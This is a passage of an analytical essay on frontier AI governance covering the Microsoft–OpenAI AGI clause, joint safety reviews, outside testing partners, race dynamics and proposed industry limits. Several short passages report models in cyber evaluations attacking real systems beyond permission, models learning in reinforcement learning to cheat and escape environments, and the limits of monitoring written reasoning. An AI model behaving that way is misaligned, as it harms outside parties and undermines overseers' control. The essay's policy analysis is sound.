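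With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights just by declaring AGI itself, which had been Microsoft's main worry. But the panel could only review a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI made no declaration, perhaps to avoid attracting regulators, the published terms gave Microsoft no way to ask the panel to decide. The terms also did not specify who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see, or how many had to agree. TechRadar noted that the announcement covered the panel in one sentence.

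Independence doesn't help much if the experts have no clear definition to apply. If the panel had been asked to judge GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its members could have accepted every test result and still disagreed about what counts as AGI. Choosing the members would then have amounted to choosing the definition. The panel might have had a more precise text, since OpenAI said in February 2026 that "the contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged. If that definition was still the profit test, applying it would have required accounting expertise more than AI expertise.

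### How the clause ended

In a joint statement that February, on the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said the announcement did not change their October terms. On April 27 they amended those terms so that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did The Decoder and the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

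They are almost certainly right about the payments, the exclusive licence and the products. But the phrase about technology progress applies only to the payments, and the April announcement leaves out Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the companies defined in October to include models meant only for internal use. The public statements do not settle whether the October wording still applies to those rights. If it does, a panel could still have to rule on AGI before 2030, and Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's most advanced unreleased work as a result.

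The companies seem to have dropped the clause because it was bad for business. OpenAI had agreed to use a large amount of Amazon's computing capacity, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action. The amendment lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and the companies presented it as a way to get "flexibility" and "certainty". Neither company said it had reached a judgement about any model. OpenAI's announcement in September that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 apparently did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

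### The promise to help a rival

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that a race in the last stages of development would leave no time for safety precautions. The details were to be worked out case by case, but OpenAI gave a typical trigger: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter had not changed by April 2026, according to Willison.

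To apply the promise, OpenAI would have to forecast a rival's progress, including on models it can't see. It could use public test scores, what the rival tells investors, and outside research such as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. It would also have to decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, which no test could settle.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate. METR's findings and Anthropic's own statement to investors about automated AI research are reasonable evidence that it is moving quickly, but a company could automate AI research without having built AGI. OpenAI could also argue that it is not behind, since it is working towards an automated researcher too. If OpenAI gave both companies a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years, Anthropic would meet OpenAI's example of a trigger, but it would be far from clear that Anthropic would get there first.

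OpenAI has not publicly invoked its charter promise to stop competing and help a competitor, and it has strong reasons not to. It would have to tell investors what it was doing, and the help might include computing, staff or research that partners had paid for. Microsoft could dispute the meaning of the AGI clause, but nobody has a comparable position under the charter, so OpenAI can decline to act without explaining why the promise's condition did not apply. A published forecast of its rivals' progress, updated every year, would make it harder to avoid that explanation.

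### A safety review shared by two companies

Microsoft also puts OpenAI's models into its own products, so both companies have to decide whether a model is ready. They set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, two years before Anthropic adopted the first public safety framework. Microsoft described the board in a 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies had jointly defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product, but Microsoft did not say what the thresholds were.

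For each review, staff at both companies prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. The board's work included looking for capabilities the model might turn out to have. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, where it could add protections such as filters or limits on conversation length. Microsoft said the joint process had covered several models, including GPT-4.

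The New Yorker found in 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on the Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance, according to a summary by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The summary also says that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, although somebody at OpenAI must have known about it to object. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

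Microsoft's accounts of its Indian tests have changed. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently come across the chatbot months before its US launch made news. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, based on "earlier models". That may well be true of the first tests, but it doesn't establish which model Microsoft used in later ones. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, then denied to The New York Times that GPT-4 had been involved. After the New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that GPT-4 had been involved.

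OpenAI had also raised concerns about the wider launch, warning Microsoft of the risks of building a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft went ahead in February 2023, and the chatbot soon told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. This was embarrassing and far from severe harm, but it suggests OpenAI was right to worry about the model's behaviour.

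Microsoft's argument has some merit, because real users find faults that testers miss. Yusuf Mehdi, one of its vice presidents, told Axios that month that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark critically. The argument applies to faults that a company can correct after a few bad conversations, but not to a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and a company doesn't know which kind of problem it has until it has reviewed the model. Mehdi's point also doesn't justify bypassing a joint board, which could have approved a small public test.

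Shared control over release protects people only if both companies must approve the release. Suppose that each company, reviewing a dangerous model on its own, would wrongly clear it 20% of the time. If both must agree and their mistakes are independent, a dangerous model is released 4% of the time. If either can go ahead alone, it is released 36% of the time, which is worse than having only one company decide. The real advantage of requiring both approvals is smaller, because both companies read the same records and both want to launch. In the India test, a requirement for joint approval appears to have become an arrangement in which either company could go ahead alone. Microsoft had the model and the search engine, so in practice it did not need OpenAI's permission.

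The developer can also skip a review. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that she did not believe Altman was telling the truth when he told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass a safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, and Dupré calls the board internal, so it may not have been the joint board. Still, a partner that relies on the developer's review needs some way to check that it took place. Requiring a signed record from the board before either company's systems could serve the model would deal with both cases.

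It is unclear how much the joint board does now. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal review whose experts received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024. Microsoft also has its own framework for frontier models. What appears to be Microsoft's filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* commits the company to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Microsoft could therefore refuse to offer a model that OpenAI considered safe. Since April, however, OpenAI has been able to sell the same model through another cloud provider, so a refusal would protect Microsoft's customers without necessarily delaying the release.

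### Partners that test models

Distributors normally receive a model with its safeguards in place, but testers often need a version with fewer safeguards, sometimes months before release. A developer that wants an outside check on a dangerous capability may therefore have to give a more dangerous version of the model to an organisation whose security it doesn't control.

This went wrong several times in 2026. Anthropic's models acted against real systems without permission during misconfigured cyber evaluations involving Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. OpenAI reported that model activity at two of its testing partners had also gone beyond the intended boundaries. A cyber evaluation tells a model to break into a target, so if the practice network is not fully isolated, the model can attack a real company while doing roughly what its testers asked.

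Such an incident is good evidence of what the model can do, because the system it broke into was real. It may be much weaker evidence that the model is willing to break rules. If the model was told that everything within reach was part of an exercise, it had some excuse for attacking what it found. The excuse is weaker if it detected signs that the target was real and carried on, so investigators need the full record of its reasoning and actions as well as the result.

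Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations on July 23 and restarted them later. The halt was a sensible response to a fault in the testing arrangements, but it also removed an independent check on the abilities that had just caused the problem. During such a halt, a developer has to rely more on its own tests or delay its judgement of any new model. Anthropic had also briefly stopped its own cyber tests, so for a short time it had less new evidence from either source.

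OpenAI was less strict with Astra's outside testers than with its own staff, some of whose work on the model it paused on August 7. It promised to provide "recommended security controls" to partners running higher-risk evaluations, but its public statement did not commit it to withholding Astra from a partner that ignored them, even though an escape from a partner's computers would be as risky as one from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have set firmer terms in private contracts, and it can always refuse to hand over a model.

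Strict security conditions could exclude small nonprofits, which may be unable to afford isolated computers, constant monitoring and a security team. The work would then go to large firms, which are more likely to have other business with the developer. The developer could instead host the tests on its own secure systems. This would be safer, and cheaper for the testers, but the developer could watch their methods and learn to train its models for the tests. That drawback seems worth accepting for the riskiest tests, provided that the testers can keep some of their questions private and bring their own tools. Governments could also run secure facilities for several testers to share, so that testers would not have to choose between independence and safety.

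### Changes made for business reasons

Developers also change partnerships for reasons unrelated to what their models can do. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought Cursor, which makes a programming tool. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed November 12 as the cut-off date. The title of OpenAI's notice, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, links the decision to the new owner rather than to a capability threshold.

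One way to tell the cases apart is by who is affected. A developer that decides a model has become too dangerous for its current terms should change those terms for every partner with similar access and security. Anthropic's halt fits this description because it covered outside cyber evaluations in general. OpenAI's decision on Cursor applied to one company after it changed hands, and programmers elsewhere could keep using the same models.

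Commercial and safety concerns sometimes overlap. A competitor that owns a large customer might use that customer's access for distillation, which would hurt OpenAI's business and could also spread dangerous abilities to a model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may have had both concerns about Cursor. Outsiders don't know its private reasoning, so they can say only that the commercial explanation is sufficient.

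The October 2025 agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that "meet requisite capability criteria". These criteria could be a safety limit, since a developer can't recall weights once it has published them. They could also protect Microsoft, whose licence would be worth less if OpenAI gave away models as good as the ones Microsoft was paying for. The companies have not published the criteria, so outsiders can't tell which purpose they serve. Either purpose would lead to a ceiling on capability, perhaps even the same one, but a safety ceiling should rise as defences improve, while a commercial one should rise whenever OpenAI has something better to sell.

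## How rivals' conduct enters the decision

A developer that holds back a dangerous model can't stop its rivals from releasing similar ones. If a rival releases an equally capable model a few months later, the public faces much the same danger, and the careful developer has lost customers and influence. Developers use this argument both to justify going ahead and to ask for limits on all developers.

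### The argument for going ahead

Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If one developer holds back, its rivals will soon build a model with the same ability.
2. The rivals will be less careful with it.
3. The developer could have used its lead to make AI safer.
4. Holding back alone therefore does little good, and may do harm.

The first premise has the best evidence. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and WPXI reports that he puts their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. But such short leads count against long pauses much more than short ones. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival could wait six weeks and still be first, which would delay the first model with a particular dangerous ability by six weeks. If it waited a year, the rival would build that model first, so the delay would be only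 three months.

The rival's speed may also depend on the leader. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If rivals copy the leader's methods or use its results to raise money, the leader's pause slows them too, and the year's wait gains more than three months.

There is much less evidence for the second premise. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Outsiders can compare the companies' published promises, and some companies promise less than others. But the worst known incidents of summer 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies to publish safety frameworks. This may be because their models were more capable or because they disclosed more. Either way, neither company has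 shown that a dangerous model would be safer under its control than under a rival's.

On the third premise, Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He says today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That is a good reason to spend longer studying them, but it doesn't show that a developer has to build the next model first.

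Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that one reason to keep building is that progress on alignment has usually been tied to progress in AI generally. For example, researchers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until they had models that reasoned in writing. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other AI systems, but he warns against using this to excuse recklessness.

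Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because building a model first does not stop a rival from building one later. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's model brings a 5% chance of disaster and the careful developer's model would add another 2%. Going ahead would then raise the total to about 7%, so it is worth doing only if being first lets the developer cut the rival's 5% to below 3%, perhaps by building defences or getting the rival to adopt better safeguards.

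Amodei believes that Anthropic's responsible practices influence its rivals, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits it. OpenAI later set narrower terms for those evaluators than Anthropic did, so rivals may be more willing to promise a practice than to adopt it in full.

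### Every developer can say the same

If three companies each believe that the other two are less careful, at least two of them are wrong. All three still have a reason to go ahead, and each can blame the others for it. David Sacks, a former adviser to Donald Trump on AI, made this complaint more bluntly in June, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown. He accused the company of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric".

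Whether the companies could escape this depends on whether each would hold back if it were sure the others would. Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if everybody holds back, 0 if it holds back alone, and 6 if it goes ahead, whatever the others do. If it thinks there is a probability q that the others will hold back, holding back is worth 10q on average, so it should hold back once q is above 60%. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In such a game, the companies mostly need reliable information about one another, which outside evaluators could supply.

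Now suppose that going ahead while the others hold back is worth 12, because the company would have the market to itself. Going ahead is then better whatever the others do (12 against 10, or 6 against 0), and information alone won't help. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would need penalties to change the outcome.

Altman and Amodei both say they are in the first situation. It is hard to know whether to believe them. Mowshowitz quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. But Anthropic then delayed its next pretraining run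 without any promise from its rivals to do the same.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic wrote rivals into their policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. Before making an adjustment, it must "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

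The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, an attacker loses little when ChatGPT refuses the same help. The reasoning is weak for accidents in training, because a rival's carelessness in isolating its models doesn't make OpenAI's own models less likely to escape.

The condition about overall risk has to be the main limit on how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. If a rival's safeguards stopped half of all attempts at misuse, OpenAI could reduce its own from stopping 99% to stopping 51% and still be more protective. That would add a lot of risk if the rival's model was expensive or hard to get, since many attackers would use OpenAI's instead. OpenAI itself judges how much risk the change would add.

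OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under this clause. It would have trouble confirming what a rival had done, since it says it doesn't know what standards its rivals follow. Confirmation would be easiest for an open-weight model, which OpenAI could download and test.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

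The condition for Anthropic's exception is much easier to meet than OpenAI's, because it depends mainly on how close a rival is rather than on what a rival has already released. Amodei's estimate of the gaps between companies implies that Anthropic would seldom have a clearly significant lead, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as significant.

The example of the three-month lead partly supports Anthropic, because a developer can't delay the rest of the world for longer than its lead. But even a small lead allows a short delay. A promise to pause for as long as the lead allowed would have made more sense than dropping the pledge whenever the lead was small. In practice Anthropic has been more cautious than its policy requires. Besides delaying pretraining, it has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines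 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Pachocki likewise writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But outsiders can hold a company to a written rule more easily than to its good intentions.

### Proposals for common limits

If all the leading developers had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind the others by stopping. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, and that an international authority like the one for nuclear energy could inspect the most powerful systems. The proposals of autumn 2026 are more detailed, but they differ on what to limit.

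In September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He did not say how to measure that rate. He wanted the companies to do this alongside legislation, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his reason, that "passing laws can take time".

Under Pachocki's proposal of November 22, developers would promise not to cross a limit based on the base model's perplexity "and other measurements" until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. An industry standard would specify both the first limit and the milestone.

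Altman and Brockman widened this on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed people, though these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their reason, that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A developer could therefore have to stop even if its model is well behaved.

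On the same day, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. The government would require risk assessments that cover internal training, tests by state agencies or licensed outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The last principle would let the authorities block training or deployment if protections were inadequate for a model's capabilities.

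| Proposal | What is measured | What a developer must show before going on | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 12 | rate of progress, with no measure named | that it has taken enough time to align and protect its models | the companies, with evaluators inside them and government support |
| Pachocki, November 22 | perplexity and other measurements | a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | developers' own commitments |
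| OpenAI, November 30 | capability relative to people, partly by perplexity | adequate safeguards, with monitoring as the main test at the first limit | not stated |
| Amodei, November 30 | capability thresholds, and time since the last advance | matching improvements in safety and security, and the end of the waiting period | government |

OpenAI's two proposals are more specific than Amodei's legislation about what a developer must be able to do before continuing, but less clear about who could stop it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, may not disagree with Amodei about this, since he had suggested in September that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce compulsory safety standards. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's November 30 post does not identify who would check compliance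 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Amodei's waiting period needs no ceiling on capability, and it slows development most when progress is fastest. Suppose AI becomes so good at research that a company can produce a new generation of models every four weeks, or 13 a year, and that each generation depends on the one before. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut this to three or four a year. If a generation took six months, the same wait would cut the number only from two a year to about 1.4. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would still allow almost nine of the four-week generations a year. These figures assume that the company does no useful work on the next model during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. The authorities would also have to define "significantly more capable", or companies could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

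Elon Musk suggested a weaker measure. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test. A company could also still use the withheld model to build a stronger one.

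### A capable model under the limit

Suppose the industry sets a minimum log-perplexity of 0.75 for base models, where lower is better. One developer stops at 0.78 and then does an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. Another reaches 0.72 and does little further training. The first developer is within the limit, but its model is much better at hacking. This could easily happen, since OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their base models' loss barely changed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raised the same problem for laws that regulate models by the scale of pretraining.

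Pachocki's "other measurements" could solve this problem, depending on how the rule combines them with perplexity, which the published proposal does not specify. If a developer has to stop when either its perplexity or its test scores cross a limit, both developers in the example stop. If both measures must cross their limits, perhaps neither does, because the first developer has not crossed the perplexity limit and the second has weak test scores.

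Amodei's capability thresholds would catch the first developer if the tests drew out what its model could do. They might let the second continue, even though a few months of reinforcement learning could make its base model the more dangerous of the two. Regulators would therefore have to test models again after later training.

Concerns about monitoring, which have little to do with hacking, may still justify stopping the second developer. Pachocki reports that as pretraining improves, OpenAI's models become much smarter even when they don't reason in writing. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can't detect the thinking it doesn't write down. A base model at 0.72 could be less capable overall than the heavily trained one at 0.78 but harder to monitor, and Pachocki's milestone is about monitoring.

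A limit on loss alone could also push developers toward riskier training. If they can't improve their base models, they are likely to spend the computing power on reinforcement learning, where models have learned to cheat and break out of their environments. Loss would work better as one of several separate triggers, so that a developer can't avoid a limit by switching methods.

### Obstacles to an agreement

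Nobody has proposed a number for the first limit, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not specify it or say when it would apply. Any choice would favour some companies over others. OpenAI has reported a model at about 0.76 and expects to enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70, while Microsoft's MAI-2 is at 0.819. A limit of 0.75 would stop OpenAI almost immediately and give Microsoft time to catch up, whereas a limit of 0.65 would let OpenAI build the models it already expects. The milestone for monitoring also needs a number. OpenAI concedes that applying the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

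Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic says it prefers capability tests to perplexity but hasn't proposed a concrete alternative. The two companies need a shared measure before they can agree on a limit.

Another difficulty is that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A Lawfare article proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission make clear that they will apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research.

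That would help companies share tests and research, but a shared limit on model capabilities is harder to defend. In a submission to the two agencies, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that the main question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. An agreement not to train better models is intended to do both. The companies couldn't count on the defence that it prevents disasters, because in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a reason for engineers to ban competitive bidding. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that imposed the limit would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying it rather than agreeing among themselves.

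Such a law would also raise concerns about competition. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that critics fear tighter rules could give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. A small developer might struggle to pay for audits that Anthropic could easily afford. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would help, since few small companies train them.

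Rules for listed companies can also delay the exchange of information. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and the company had to be careful about what it told the public during a quiet period that lasted until December 14. Mowshowitz adds that investors can sue over important omissions from a prospectus, so if Anthropic published a revealing figure for its models just after the sale, they could ask why the prospectus had left it out. This is a real reason for caution, but a limited one. Microsoft, which has been listed for decades, published its figure within days of OpenAI's, and Kaplan has since published a loss curve for Anthropic.

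If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind and don't join a pause, American companies can pause together for only about that long before the Chinese developers catch up. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting models against theft and distillation. These measures would allow a longer pause, but they may make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the September essay as an attempt to keep China out of global AI governance.

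The closest thing to a common agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Altman says the companies also agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and none of its reported terms limits model capabilities. Earlier that month he had rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

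Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Microsoft and China's AI companies are not among the six signatories, so they never made those commitments.
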